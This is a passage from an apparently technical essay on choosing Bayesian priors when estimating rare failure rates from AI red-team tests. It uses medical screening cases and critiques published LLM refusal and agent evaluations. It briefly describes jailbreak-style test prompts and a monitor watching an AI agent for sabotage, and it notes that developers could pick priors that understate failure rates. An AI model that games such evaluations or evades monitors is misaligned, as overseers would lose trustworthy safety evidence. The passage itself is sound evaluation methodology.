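Kerman defends average coverage as the right criterion for a regulator who monitors a long sequence of drug trials. If the true rates in the sequence follow the prior, Bayesian 95% intervals cover the truth in exactly 95% of trials. This requires the prior to describe the actual rates, which Kerman thinks is unrealistic for the uniform prior because drug trials do not have rates clustered around one half. The uniform prior would be even less realistic for serious failures of well-defended AI models.

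### The contrast agent and the newborn

Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should stop using noninformative priors for these problems and put what they know into the prior. In their contrast-agent example, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, while their Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior gives 0.11%.

A hospital that compared the new agent's 1.8% bound with the old agent's known reaction rate of 0.15% would stay with the old agent. Even if the new agent were harmless, about 2,000 patients would have to receive it without a reaction before its bound fell to 0.15%. Using the bound this way would expose patients to a known risk for longer, even though it looks cautious.

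The informative prior also has a weakness, because Winkler and colleagues chose it to match only two beliefs, one about the rate's mean and one about its 95th percentile. Kerman shows, with a nearly identical example, that two different Beta distributions can match such a pair of beliefs. For the contrast agent, the second distribution is roughly Beta(0.224, 149). After the 167 patients without a reaction, it gives an upper bound of about 0.35%, three times the published figure.

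The two priors differ most near zero. Beta(0.042,27.96) gives a 66% probability that the new agent causes a serious reaction in fewer than one patient in a million, and the second prior gives 15%. A doctor who expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one would probably reject the 66%, but neither of the two questions would have revealed that figure. Winkler and colleagues also try other prior weights with the same mean, and the upper bound never exceeds 0.4%. So the gap between the informative priors and the rule of three is robust, although the exact value of 0.11% depends on the choice of prior.

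Their other example is based on a real case, which Smith and Winkler (1999) describe in *Casey's Problem*. In 1995, an experimental blood test indicated that Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, lacked an enzyme for digesting certain fats, a condition that can kill infants without warning. About 13,000 newborns had taken the test before her, and Casey was the first to test positive. Her doctor put the probability that she had the condition at 80% to 90%.

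Smith and Winkler estimated that 1 in 250,000 newborns has the condition and that the test detects 99.9% of cases. If f is the false-positive rate, the probability that a baby who tests positive has the condition is approximately

0.000004 / (0.000004 + f).

The result depends on f, and the only direct evidence about f was 0 false positives in 13,000 tests. The table shows what different estimates of f imply for Casey.

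| Estimate of f | Value | Probability that Casey has the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0 | 100% |
| Rule-of-three upper bound | 1 in 4,333 | 1.7% |
| Posterior mean, uniform prior | 1 in 13,000 | 4.9% |
| Posterior mean, Jeffreys prior | 1 in 26,000 | 9.4% |
| Posterior mean, neutral prior | 1 in 39,000 | 13.5% |
| Posterior mean, Beta(0.01,0.01) | 1 in 1.3 million | 84% |
| Posterior mean, Smith and Winkler's Beta(1,999) | 1 in 14,000 | 5.3% |

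Using the upper bound for the test's false-positive rate may seem cautious, but it lowers the estimated chance that the baby is affected, because a positive result is weaker evidence when false positives are common. Parents told 1.7% might feel less need for follow-up tests than parents told 5.3%. Winkler and colleagues use this case to argue that a conservative input can backfire, because the analyst may not know whether a later calculation will make the result less cautious. Similarly, if an automated monitor that watches an AI agent for sabotage has never raised a false alarm, using the upper bound on its false-alarm rate could make its first alarm look less serious.

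The noninformative priors give results ranging from 4.9% to 84% for the same data, and the result from Beta(0.01,0.01) comes close to the doctor's intuition. Smith and Winkler suspect that the doctor took a clean record as proof that the false-positive rate was essentially zero. Calculating with a prior that puts most of its probability near zero leads to the same conclusion.

Smith and Winkler chose Beta(1,999) because other screening tests they knew of had false-positive rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. They thought the new test could be very accurate but might also disappoint, so they took 1 in 1,000 as the mean and gave it the weight of 1,000 observations. The weight matters a great deal. With the same mean but a weight of 100, the probability for Casey would have been 34%. They considered such combinations and settled on a range of 1% to 10%.

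Follow-up tests showed that Casey was healthy. As Smith and Winkler acknowledge, this does not prove the doctor wrong, since a baby with an 80% to 90% chance of having the condition could still be healthy. The screening programme's later record is better evidence. By 1999 it had tested 93,000 newborns and produced two false positives, including Casey's. Putting 2 in 93,000 into the formula gives 16%, or 27% if we count only false positives for Casey's condition. The 5.3% estimate was therefore probably too low, though it was much closer than the doctor's.

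*On Uncertainty in Medical Testing* (Winkler and Smith, 2004) shows why the posterior mean is the right summary for a single patient. The probability that the next healthy baby tests positive is the average of the false-positive rate f over the analyst's posterior, which is the posterior mean of f. The formula needs no further adjustment for uncertainty about f, provided that this uncertainty is independent of the uncertainty about how common the condition is.

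They also point out that Casey's positive result is itself evidence about f, since a positive result is more likely if the test gives many false positives. Calculating Casey's probability for each possible f and then averaging the results using the distribution of f from the 13,000 earlier tests ignores this evidence, and gives 14% instead of 5%.

### Should a regulator want candour or a bound?

Winkler and colleagues advise analysts to be candid rather than conservative, by putting all their information into the prior, reporting the whole posterior distribution and letting each user take from it what the decision requires. A developer needs expected failure rates to choose between two models and the distribution of future counts to decide how many staff to assign to incidents, and one upper bound can't provide both.

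I find this persuasive for someone analysing their own decision. Casey's father wanted the true probability and had nothing to gain from a flattering one. But when an AI developer reports to a regulator, a lower failure rate may help it release a product, and it could get a lower estimate through its choice of prior. In the contrast-agent example, two distributions that fit the same stated beliefs gave bounds of 0.11% and 0.35%, and an analyst could honestly have chosen either.

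The exact bound leaves much less room for the analyst's choices. When a test finds no failures, the bound depends only on n, so outsiders can recalculate it without knowing or trusting anyone's beliefs. Its guarantee also holds for every true rate, including rates the developer considers unlikely. The bound does assume that the trials are independent draws from the right population, as does a Bayesian analysis with the same likelihood.

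Statisticians had a similar dispute over the paper by Brown and colleagues. Brown and colleagues called the exact Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" because its coverage is often well above 95%. George Casella replied that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta also preferred too much coverage to too little, and showed that other exact methods could guarantee at least 95% coverage with intervals only slightly longer than the Jeffreys intervals. For a regulator worried about serious harm, an interval that is a little too wide is probably a minor problem.

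An upper bound is suitable when a regulator asks whether a model's failure rate is below a fixed limit. A high rate can only count against the model, so the bound errs on the side of caution, as the regulator intends. In Casey's case, the bound misled because a high false-positive rate made the disease less likely. An upper bound also misleads when someone uses it as an estimate, for example by multiplying 0.60% by ten million uses and announcing 60,000 expected failures.

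*Inferring the success parameter p of a binomial model from small samples* suggests avoiding this by reading the limit as a "sensitivity bound", which roughly separates the high rates that the experiment excludes from the low rates about which it provides no evidence. On this reading, 500 trials without a failure give a regulator good evidence against failure rates above 0.60%. A developer who wants to claim a much lower rate has to supply other evidence, and a prior is one way to state that evidence openly enough for others to dispute it.

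## Why do errors grow when many prompts are scored together?

In most red-team tests, testers take a fixed set of harmful prompts, sample the model's answer to each one several times, and report an average over the set. Each prompt has its own failure rate, and a Bayesian analysis needs a prior for each rate.

The simplest approach gives every prompt the same noninformative prior and treats the prompts as independent. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this for refusals of harmful requests. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) applies a similar method to mathematics benchmarks, with a separate prior on the outcomes of each question.

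The Jeffreys prior works fairly well for a single prompt. After ten samples without a failure, it gives a mean failure rate of 4.5% and a 95% upper bound of 17%, and ten samples could hardly justify a much stronger claim. Averaging over prompts causes problems.

### A thousand prompts without a failure

Suppose testers sample 1,000 prompts ten times each and record no failures. Under the Jeffreys prior, the posterior for each prompt is Beta(0.5, 10.5), with a mean of 0.5/11 = 4.5% and a standard deviation of 6.0 percentage points. The average of the 1,000 rates has the same mean, but because the analysis treats the prompts as independent, its standard deviation is only 6.0/√1,000 = 0.19 points. The 95% interval for the average failure rate runs from 4.2% to 4.9%.

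This is inconsistent with the test results. An average rate of 4.2% would produce about 420 failures in 10,000 samples, and the chance of seeing none would be less than 1 in 10^186. The exact 95% upper bound for 0 failures in 10,000 is 0.03%. That bound holds for the average over these prompts even if some have much higher failure rates than others, because, for a given average, zero failures are most likely when every prompt has the same rate.

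Other noninformative priors make the same mistake to different degrees.

| Prior on each prompt | Imaginary failures added in total | Mean of the average rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1,000 | 8.3% | 7.9% to 8.8% |
| Jeffreys | 500 | 4.5% | 4.2% to 4.9% |
| Neutral | 333 | 3.1% | 2.8% to 3.4% |

The three intervals don't overlap, and even the lowest starts more than 90 times above the exact bound.

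Averaging doesn't cancel these errors because they are all in the same direction. The prior adds half an imaginary failure to every prompt, and no prompt has a real failure. Over 1,000 prompts, that makes 500 imaginary failures in 11,000 real and imaginary trials, or 4.5%. Testing more prompts adds imaginary failures in proportion, so the estimate stays at 4.5% while the interval narrows around it, from 3.4% to 5.8% with 100 prompts to 4.51% to 4.58% with 100,000.

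The estimate also depends on how testers divide their samples. The next table shows four ways to divide 10,000 samples under the Jeffreys prior when none of the samples is a failure.

| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Imaginary failures added | Mean of the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.005% |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.50% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 500 | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 25% |

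Under independent Jeffreys priors, a model with no observed failures looks worse as testers cover more prompts. Covering more prompts is still usually good practice, since testers learn more about the range of requests that users might make.

The problem is visible in the priors even before the test. A Jeffreys prior is vague about a single prompt's failure rate, but a thousand independent ones together imply a 95% probability that the average failure rate lies between 47.8% and 52.2%. Independence also means that results on some prompts don't change the estimates for others. If 999 prompts pass every sample, the predicted failure rate for the untested thousandth is still 50%.

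Statisticians know this problem from other settings. *Overall Objective Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2015) gives an example with 1,000 possible categories and three observations, two in one category and one in another. The Jeffreys prior adds half an imaginary observation to every category, so the 998 empty categories get 499 in total, and the two categories that contain all the data get a combined posterior probability of only 0.8%.

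Their other example involves many unknown quantities, each measured once with a standard error of 1. A flat prior gives a sensible answer for each quantity separately. But the estimated average of their squares is too high by 2, and the posterior concentrates tightly around that wrong value as the number of quantities grows. Replacing the flat prior with a very wide normal distribution changes almost nothing. Berger and colleagues write that they know of no problem with several parameters in which they would recommend the Jeffreys rule.

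For the 1,000 categories, they recommend adding about 1/1,000 of an observation to each, so that the whole table gets one imaginary observation. *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) raises the case closest to red-teaming, a large set of independent Beta(1/2,1/2) priors, and leaves open whether these priors are still sensible when used together. The example above shows that they are not sensible for estimating an average over prompts.

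Copying the 1/1,000 repair would mean using a Beta(0.001, 0.001) prior for each prompt. After the clean test, this gives a reasonable average failure rate of 0.01%. However, it makes the estimates for individual prompts overconfident, because after only ten samples it gives each prompt a 99% probability of having a failure rate below one in a million.

### A hundred harmful prompts and a U-shaped prior

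Longjohn and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on the 100 harmful requests in the public JailbreakBench set, with added instructions to begin each answer with a sentence of agreement. When the model always chose its most likely next word, it refused 98 of the 100. The researchers then sampled answers with randomness, as in ordinary use, and analysed the results with 10 and with 50 answers per prompt.

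They give each prompt's refusal probability a Beta(0.5,0.5) prior and calculate how many of the 100 prompts have a refusal probability above 95%. With 50 answers per prompt, the most probable number is 94. They take this as a sign that four more prompts fall below the threshold than the single deterministic pass revealed. With 10 answers per prompt, lower numbers are more probable, because ten refusals are too few to establish that a prompt passes such a high threshold. They also find at least one prompt that the model almost never refuses.

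They use the Beta(0.5,0.5) prior because it is U-shaped, and they weakly expect a model to either refuse a given request nearly every time or answer it nearly every time. This is a sensible belief about single prompts and an important advantage over the uniform prior. But the prior is also symmetric. It implies that about 14 of the 100 prompts have a refusal probability above 95%, that another 14 have one below 5%, and that the average refusal probability over the set is between 43% and 57%. Nobody would expect this of a model trained to refuse such requests.

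The effect on the count is large when each prompt has few samples. Suppose the model had refused each of the 100 prompts in all ten samples. The analysis would give each prompt a 69% probability of passing the 95% threshold, so the expected number of passing prompts would be only about 69. The probability that all 100 pass would be less than one in a quadrillion. The lowest refusal probability in the set would have a median of about 70%, even though no prompt had drawn a harmful answer.

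Taking 50 samples per prompt greatly reduces the error. If the model had refused every prompt 50 times out of 50, the expected number of prompts passing the threshold would be about 98. But roughly two of the four extra prompts in the published result could still come from the prior and the limited sampling rather than from harmful answers. The threshold is also lenient, since a prompt that fails once in 25 attempts passes. With a threshold of 99.9%, the same perfect refusals would give an expected number of 25.

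Longjohn and colleagues saw part of this in simulations. When they set every prompt's refusal probability to 0.999999, the analysis needed many samples per prompt to conclude that all 100 prompts pass. They call this behaviour conservative, which is fair for an auditor who wants to avoid certifying a bad prompt. The term fits less well when the goal is to estimate how many prompts are bad, because the error grows with the number of prompts. They also identify the assumption behind this behaviour, that the prompts are independent, and suggest relaxing it with hierarchical modelling.

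### Partial pooling

In a hierarchical model, each prompt's failure rate comes from a shared Beta(rm, r(1-m)) distribution, where m is the mean failure rate across the population of prompts and r is the distribution's concentration. When r is large, all prompts have failure rates close to m, and when r is near zero, almost every prompt either always fails or never fails. The analyst gives m and r their own priors, called hyperpriors, and estimates both from all the prompts together.

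For given values of m and r, a prompt with y failures in n samples has the posterior mean

(1-B)(y/n) + Bm, with B = r/(r+n).

*Data-dependent Posterior Propriety of Bayesian Beta-Binomial-Logit Model* (Tak and Morris, 2015) calls B the shrinkage factor, the weight that the estimate gives to the group instead of the prompt's own record. Combining the two in this way is called partial pooling, and r acts as a number of imaginary trials. Independent Jeffreys priors are the special case in which the analyst sets m to 50% and r to 1 and never revises them. With ten samples per prompt, B is then 1/11, and one eleventh of 50% is the 4.5% from the earlier example.

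If the 1,000 prompts instead produce 50 failures in 10,000 samples, the estimate of m will be near 0.5%. With r equal to 1, a prompt without failures now gets an estimate of 0.045%, a hundredth of the Jeffreys figure.

The concentration, r, determines how far a bad prompt's estimate stands out. A prompt that failed five times out of ten gets an estimate of 45% if r is 1, but only 5% if r is 100. The data can help to choose r, which must be low if the 50 failures come from five prompts that failed every time, and is probably high if they come from 50 prompts that failed once each.

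A test without failures gives no such help. When the mean rate is close to zero, a clean test is almost certain whatever r is, but r determines how much evidence that test provides about m. If every prompt has the same failure rate, the test is equivalent to 10,000 independent trials. If each prompt either always fails or never fails, one sample shows which, the other nine add nothing, and the test is equivalent to 1,000 trials. The table shows the cases in between.

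| Concentration r | Equivalent number of independent trials | 95% upper bound on the population's mean rate |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 1,270 | 0.24% |
| 1 | 2,930 | 0.10% |
| 10 | 7,190 | 0.04% |
| Very large | 10,000 | 0.03% |

These bounds apply to new prompts from the same population, so they are the ones a developer needs to predict failure rates in use. The 0.03% bound on the average failure rate over the 1,000 tested prompts holds for any r. Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 5, with ten attempts at each scenario, has the same ambiguity.

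Partial pooling still removes most of the error. A uniform prior on m adds one imaginary failure to the whole test, while separate uniform priors on each prompt add a thousand in total. Even the worst bound in the table is far below the 8.3% that separate priors produce.

Tak and Morris prove that when all counts are zero, the analyst cannot avoid choosing r by giving it a noninformative hyperprior. If the hyperprior on r is improper, the posterior is improper too, because the likelihood never becomes small enough at extreme values of r to make the posterior's total finite.

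A flat prior on the log-odds of m also fails, even with a proper hyperprior on r, for the same reason Haldane's prior fails for a single rate. Tak and Morris illustrate this with two biased coins, each tossed twice. The posterior is proper unless all four tosses land the same way, and a red-team test without failures corresponds to all tails.

Tak and Morris found published analyses in which researchers unknowingly used improper posteriors, a published proposition that wrongly guaranteed a proper posterior for any data, and an incorrect condition for a proper posterior in a well-known 2013 textbook by Gelman and colleagues. Anyone analysing a clean test therefore needs real information about both m and r. The information about r could come from measuring how much failure rates vary across prompts in models that do fail.

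### The UK AI Security Institute's priors

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built partial pooling into a general tool called *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). It combines information from related tasks, with levels for the model, domain, subdomain and sometimes the individual task. The researchers argue that this gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, which matters when one attempt by an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars.

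The framework works on the log-odds scale. The overall mean has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The standard deviations between models, domains and tasks have half-normal priors (the positive half of a normal distribution) with scales from 0.1 to 1. Luettgau and colleagues call these priors mildly informative. They reject the uniform prior as often unreasonable because evaluators usually know something about how hard a task is. But Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, say the framework relies on noninformative priors.

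Neither label is much help in judging rare failures, so it is better to convert the prior to probabilities. A normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the log-odds gives a 95% probability that the rate is between 12% and 88%. That range fits the published examples, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning.

For a failure rate, however, the same prior is very informative, because it gives odds of about 1 in 460,000 that the rate is below 1%. If an analyst applies it to a single rate shared by all 10,000 clean samples, the prior still pulls the posterior median up to 0.07%, and the probability that the rate exceeds the exact bound of 0.03% is about 98%.

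Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the prior and checking that they look reasonable, which would catch this error. Under this prior, fewer than one in ten million 500-trial tests would find no failures, and any red-teamer would see that this is wrong. The danger is reusing the priors without this check. The HiBayES software is meant for repeated evaluations and includes ready-made statistical models, so an evaluator could easily carry priors over from a capability test to a safety test.

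Their work with agents is relevant to the choice of r. They ran four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks, a model succeeded either every time or never. A statistical model with a separate success rate for each task, drawn from a shared Beta distribution, predicted these results better than one without separate rates.

The prior on that Beta distribution's concentration was Gamma(1, 0.1), which has a mean of 10 and gives only a 10% probability to values below 1. With 11,650 observations that include both successes and failures, the data can correct this prior. Data from a safety test without failures can't correct it, so the prior would favour bounds near 0.04%. If harmful behaviour is as all-or-nothing as success on GAIA, the correct bound for 1,000 prompts is closer to 0.3%.

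### Widening the prior on the log-odds

If a standard deviation of 1 makes the prior too narrow, increasing it soon creates a different problem. A normal distribution that looks wide and flat on the log-odds scale puts most of its probability on failure rates very close to 0 or 1. The table shows what several standard deviations imply for one failure rate and for a test of 500 trials that all have that rate.

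| Standard deviation on the log-odds | Probability that the rate is below 1% or above 99% | Chance that 500 trials give either no failures or 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 2.5 | 6.6% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 65% | 50% |
| 100 | 96% | 95% |

A tester who picks a standard deviation of 10 is making a strong prediction that the model will probably either almost never fail or almost always fail, even if they meant to assume very little.

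Evans and Jang (2011) found the same thing for logistic regression, the standard model for how a yes-or-no outcome depends on other variables, in *Weak Informativity and the Information in One Prior Relative to Another*. They judge how informative a prior is by how often it would conflict with the data, compared with a base prior that the analyst believes. Their example is an experiment that gave each of 20 animals one of four doses of a toxin and counted the deaths.

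For the average of a normal measurement, a wider prior is always less informative by this standard, but in the toxin experiment, only priors within a limited range of widths are less informative. As the prior on the overall level of risk widens while the rest stays fixed, its predictions converge on two results, either every animal surviving or every animal dying. Evans and Jang call this "definitely not desirable" and conclude that intuition is a poor guide to priors in logistic models.

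After a test with no failures, the prior's width largely determines the estimated failure rate. If 10,000 samples share one rate and none fails, the posterior median is about 1 in a million with a prior standard deviation of 10, and about 1 in 10^32 with a standard deviation of 100. Berger and colleagues warn that this makes very wide priors more dangerous than flat ones. A flat prior on the log-odds has no valid posterior here, so the software will usually fail visibly. A very wide prior is proper, so the software returns a number, and the analyst learns that it is arbitrary only by trying other widths.

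The estimate also depends on whether the analyst puts the prior on one shared rate or on each prompt's rate. A prior with a standard deviation of 10 gives a posterior mean of 0.0015% when it applies to one rate shared by all 10,000 samples. If the same prior applies separately to each of 1,000 prompts, the posterior mean of the average rate is about 1%, more than 30 times the exact upper bound.

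## What is a weakly informative prior, and what does it rule out?

Noninformative priors leave out things almost everybody knows about rare failures, while fully informative priors depend heavily on the analyst's choices, as the contrast-agent example showed. In the 2000s, the statistician Andrew Gelman proposed a compromise, the weakly informative prior, which popular Bayesian software now uses by default.

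### Deliberately leaving information out

Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, called a prior weakly informative if it is proper and the information it provides is "intentionally weaker than whatever actual prior knowledge is available". Most problems have natural limits that nobody would dispute, and the prior uses little beyond those limits. Gelman also treated any such prior as provisional. If the posterior makes no sense, the analyst must know something that the prior left out, and should add it.

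*Weakly informative priors* (Gelman and Jakulin, 2007) compares the aims of three kinds of prior. An informative prior is part of a full model of how the data arise. A noninformative prior is meant to let the data determine the estimate, whatever the true value is. A weakly informative prior has the more modest aim of keeping estimates stable.

In logistic regression, if an input perfectly predicts the outcome in the sample, the best-fitting coefficient is infinite. A red-team test with no failures is the simplest case, since the best-fitting log-odds are minus infinity. Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008), in *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*, wanted a default prior that would prevent this without expert knowledge of each problem. A change of 5 in the log-odds moves a probability from 1% to 50%, or from 50% to 99%. They reasoned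 that inputs rarely move a probability all the way from 1% to 99%, so the prior should make changes of 10 improbable. They chose a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 2.5, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has much heavier tails.

This default can add little information compared with the data. *Prior sample size extensions for assessing prior impact and prior–likelihood discordance* (2014) applied it to a regression that predicts lupus from 55 observations, and found that the prior added about as much information as two to six more observations, or at most 10% of what the data supplied.

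But a prior that is weak for one quantity can be strong for another. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Gelman describes a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 as very weak and one with a standard deviation of 1 as a generic weakly informative choice. This advice is for quantities that analysts have already scaled to be around 1 in size. The earlier table of standard deviations showed that neither prior is weak on the log-odds of a failure rate.

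### Beautiful parents and daughters

The usual argument for weakly informative priors relies on examples where a flat prior leads to a conclusion nobody should believe. *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) gives one such example, a published claim that attractive parents have more daughters. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the share of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive parents than among everyone else's, with a standard error of 3.3 points.

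Under a flat prior on the difference, the posterior has a mean of 8 points and a standard deviation of 3.3. That gives a 99.2% probability that attractive parents really are more likely to have girls, and a 50% probability that the difference is larger than 8 points.

The share of girls among births is very stable, at about 48.5%. It differs by about half a point between white and black Americans, and by similar or smaller amounts between younger and older mothers or between seasons. A survey interviewer's rating of a parent's looks is unlikely to matter more than these factors.

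The weakly informative prior in this example is a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which allows differences of up to about one point. When the prior and the likelihood are both normal and the prior is centred on zero, the posterior mean is the observed difference times a weight:

8 × 0.5^2 / (0.5^2 + 3.3^2) = 8 × 0.022 = 0.18 points.

The paper also tries a strong prior, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points.

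| Prior on the difference | Posterior mean and standard deviation, in points | Probability that attractive parents have more girls |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 8 ± 3.3 | 99.2% |
| Weak (standard deviation 0.5) | 0.2 ± 0.5 | 64% |
| Strong (standard deviation 0.1) | 0.007 ± 0.1 | 53% |

The weak and strong priors give estimates that differ by a factor of about 25, but under either prior, the survey provides almost no evidence of an effect, and any effect is too small to be of interest. Analysts can therefore agree on this conclusion even if they disagree about how small a plausible difference is.

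Failure rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 million are both close to zero, but the difference matters to a developer with millions of users.

The same paper has a brief example that is closer to red-teaming. Almost any prior gives a usable answer when 40 of 75 trials succeed, but analysts have to be very careful about the prior when all 75 succeed. A red-team test with no failures is like the second case because every trial has the same outcome.

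### Air denser than a neutron star

The term "unphysical" comes from an air pollution example in *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (Gabry, Simpson and colleagues, 2017), which estimates the concentration of fine particles around the world. The data came from 2,980 ground monitors, with few in Africa and central Asia, and satellite estimates for everywhere else. The model predicts the logarithm of the measured concentration from the logarithm of the satellite estimate, using a line that can differ between regions.

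They first gave the intercept, the slope and the regional differences very wide priors that statisticians sometimes recommend as vague. Then they ran a prior predictive check, simulating data from the priors alone, and got impossible concentrations.

Simpson explained how impossible the simulated air was in a blog post, *Against Arianism 2*. With concentrations in micrograms per cubic metre, the natural logarithm of the density is about 28 for concrete and about 60 for a neutron star, and both values were too low to appear on the chart of simulated air. Simpson (2019), in *Esther Williams in the Harold Holt Memorial Swimming Pool*, repeated the comparison in a lecture and concluded that people reason badly about logarithms and should always check values on the natural scale.

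We can improve on these priors without knowing anything about air pollution. Simpson says it is enough to know that people who try to breathe concrete die, so the prior should not generate values above 28. Simpson also concedes that the original priors did little harm in this example, because the data were strong enough to overwhelm them. They do harm in models where the data contain little information about some parameters.

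The replacement priors had standard deviations of 1 and were centred on an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, values that would mean the satellite is right on average. They still sometimes generated concentrations above 22,000 micrograms per cubic metre, far higher than anyone would expect, so Gabry and colleagues consider them only weakly informative. By their definition, the data simulated from a weakly informative prior should include every plausible data set, even extreme ones, but none that is completely implausible.

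The vague priors also predict absurdly low densities. They are symmetric around zero on the log scale, so they predict log densities below -60 as often as above 60. A log density of -60 is less than one hydrogen atom in a hundred million cubic metres. That is as physically impossible for polluted air as the density of a neutron star, so the density in this example has natural limits at both ends.

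### Counting conflicts with the data

These descriptions leave the analyst to judge what is weak. For the toxin experiment, Evans and Jang instead used a formal definition to compare a prior with the base prior that the analyst believes.

One definition of a weakly informative prior is based on how often the prior conflicts with the data. To check for a conflict, an analyst uses the prior predictive distribution to add up the probabilities of all results that are no more probable than the observed one. If the total is small, say below 5%, the result was surprising under that prior and counts as a conflict. A second prior is weakly informative relative to a base prior if it would produce conflicts no more often than the base prior does when results follow the base prior's predictions. The definition also gives a scale, since an analyst can look for a prior that would produce, for example,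 half as many conflicts as the base prior.

Their example has 20 trials and a base prior of Beta(6,6), which gives a 95% probability that the rate is between 23% and 77%. Among the symmetric priors Beta(a,a), those with *a* between 1 and 12.36 are weakly informative at every threshold for a conflict. This range includes values above 6, even though those priors are more concentrated than the base, because 20 trials have only 21 possible results. The values above 6 drop out of the range as the number of trials grows.

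Statisticians derived the Jeffreys prior, with *a* equal to 1/2, to add little information, but it is outside this range and so fails a reasonable test of weakness. It gives more weight to failure rates near 0 and 1 than to those in between, so it would often conflict with the middling results that the base prior predicts.

For rare failures, though, the definition is too lenient towards the uniform prior. That prior makes every count of failures equally probable, so no result can conflict with it, and by this definition no prior is weaker. Yet after 500 trials without a failure, an analyst who uses it would still expect about 20,000 failures in ten million uses.

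Evans and Jang partly guard against this by requiring the second prior to have roughly the same location as the base prior. A uniform prior, with a mean of 50%, would not qualify if the base prior were centred on 0.1%. But applying this requirement means accepting the base prior's location, which is in dispute for rare failures.

### Ruling out high rates

In red-teaming, a weakly informative prior would naturally rule out failure rates that are too high to be believable. Suppose everyone agrees that a well-defended model fails in fewer than 10% of trials. The analyst can then cut off the uniform prior at 10%, giving equal probability to all rates below that and none to rates above it. The table shows the 95% upper bound after clean tests of three sizes, for this cap and some stricter ones.

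| Prior | 0 failures in 10 | 0 failures in 50 | 0 failures in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no cap | 23.8% | 5.7% | 0.60% |
| Uniform up to 10% | 9.1% | 5.5% | 0.60% |
| Uniform up to 1% | 0.95% | 0.94% | 0.57% |
| Uniform up to 0.1% | 0.095% | 0.095% | 0.094% |

The 10% cap makes a large difference with ten trials but almost none with 500, because by then the data have reduced the posterior probability of a rate above 10% to less than one in 10^22, even under the uncapped uniform prior.

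A cap changes the result only if it is close to 3/n or below it, and then it largely determines the result. A tester who assumes that the rate is below 0.1% and reports a bound of 0.094% after 500 trials has learned almost nothing from them. A cap low enough to affect a test of normal size therefore needs its own justification, because any cap that everyone accepts is too high to have an effect.

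A hard cap is also risky because the true failure rate may be above it. If the cap is 1% and the test finds 50 failures in 500 trials, the posterior mean is 0.98%, even though 10% of the trials failed. A case study by the developers of Stan, a program for Bayesian analysis, recommends gradual limits instead, because a sharp cut-off also rules out fairly reasonable values just beyond it.

The case study uses simulated data on a company's daily income to show that even gradual limits can fail. When the true income was ten times the prior's scale, a normal prior kept the posterior well below the true value. A Cauchy prior with the same scale has heavier tails, which let the posterior move to the right value.

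Stan's case study describes a weakly informative prior as setting a scale, with reasonable values below it and extreme values above. This description fits the published examples well, where priors rule out dense air, large differences in the sex ratio and, in Gelman and Jakulin's summary, "huge values" of the variation between groups. For failure rates, the scale separates the wrong values, because 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a billion both fall below it.

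### The rates below 1/n

If a test of n trials finds no failures, the estimate depends mainly on how the prior spreads its probability over rates below about 1/n. A simple example is a prior that is flat in log p, which is almost the same as Haldane's prior when p is small. The flat prior needs a lowest permitted rate, or floor, to keep its total probability finite.

If the floor is 10^-8, the prior covers eight factors of ten, from 1 in 100 million to 1. The table shows the posterior for several floors after 500 trials with no failures.

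| Floor | Mean of p | Median of p | 95% upper bound | Probability that p is below 1 in a million | Chance of no failures in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 0.028% | 1 in 29,000 | 0.15% | 0% | under 0.001% |
| 10^-8 | 0.017% | 1 in 300,000 | 0.10% | 40% | 16% |
| 10^-12 | 0.010% | 1 in 30 million | 0.05% | 66% | 52% |
| 10^-20 | 0.005% | 1 in 300 billion | 0.02% | 82% | 75% |

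Lowering the prior's floor from 10^-8 to 10^-12 halves the upper bound and raises the probability of a rate below one in a million from 40% to 66%. The test results and the prior's relative probabilities for rates above 10^-8 stay the same.

The formula explains why. For a floor f, the posterior's total before rescaling is very close to

ln(1/f) - ln(n) - 0.58.

With n = 500, this is 11.6 for a floor of 10^-8 and 20.8 for a floor of 10^-12. The difference of 9.2 is the natural logarithm of 10,000, and it comes entirely from rates between 10^-12 and 10^-8, which are too low to distinguish from zero with 500 tests. Lowering the floor therefore reduces the probability of every higher rate by the same factor.

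Gelman described the same problem for the variation between groups in a hierarchical model. A flat prior on the logarithm of that variation gives no valid posterior, and cutting the prior off at a low value makes the posterior depend strongly on the cut-off. This happens because the likelihood approaches a positive value as the variation approaches zero, just as (1-p)^n approaches 1 as p approaches zero. Gelman solved this by making the prior flat in the variation itself instead of its logarithm. For a failure rate, this would mean going back to the uniform prior.

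To get an exact 95% bound as low as the ones these priors give after 500 clean trials, testers would need about 3,100 clean trials for the prior with the 10^-8 floor and about 6,000 for the one with the 10^-12 floor. The priors therefore lower the bound as much as about 2,600 and 5,500 additional clean trials would. In the lupus regression, by contrast, the default prior contributed at most a tenth as much as the data.

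### The published defaults have the same problem

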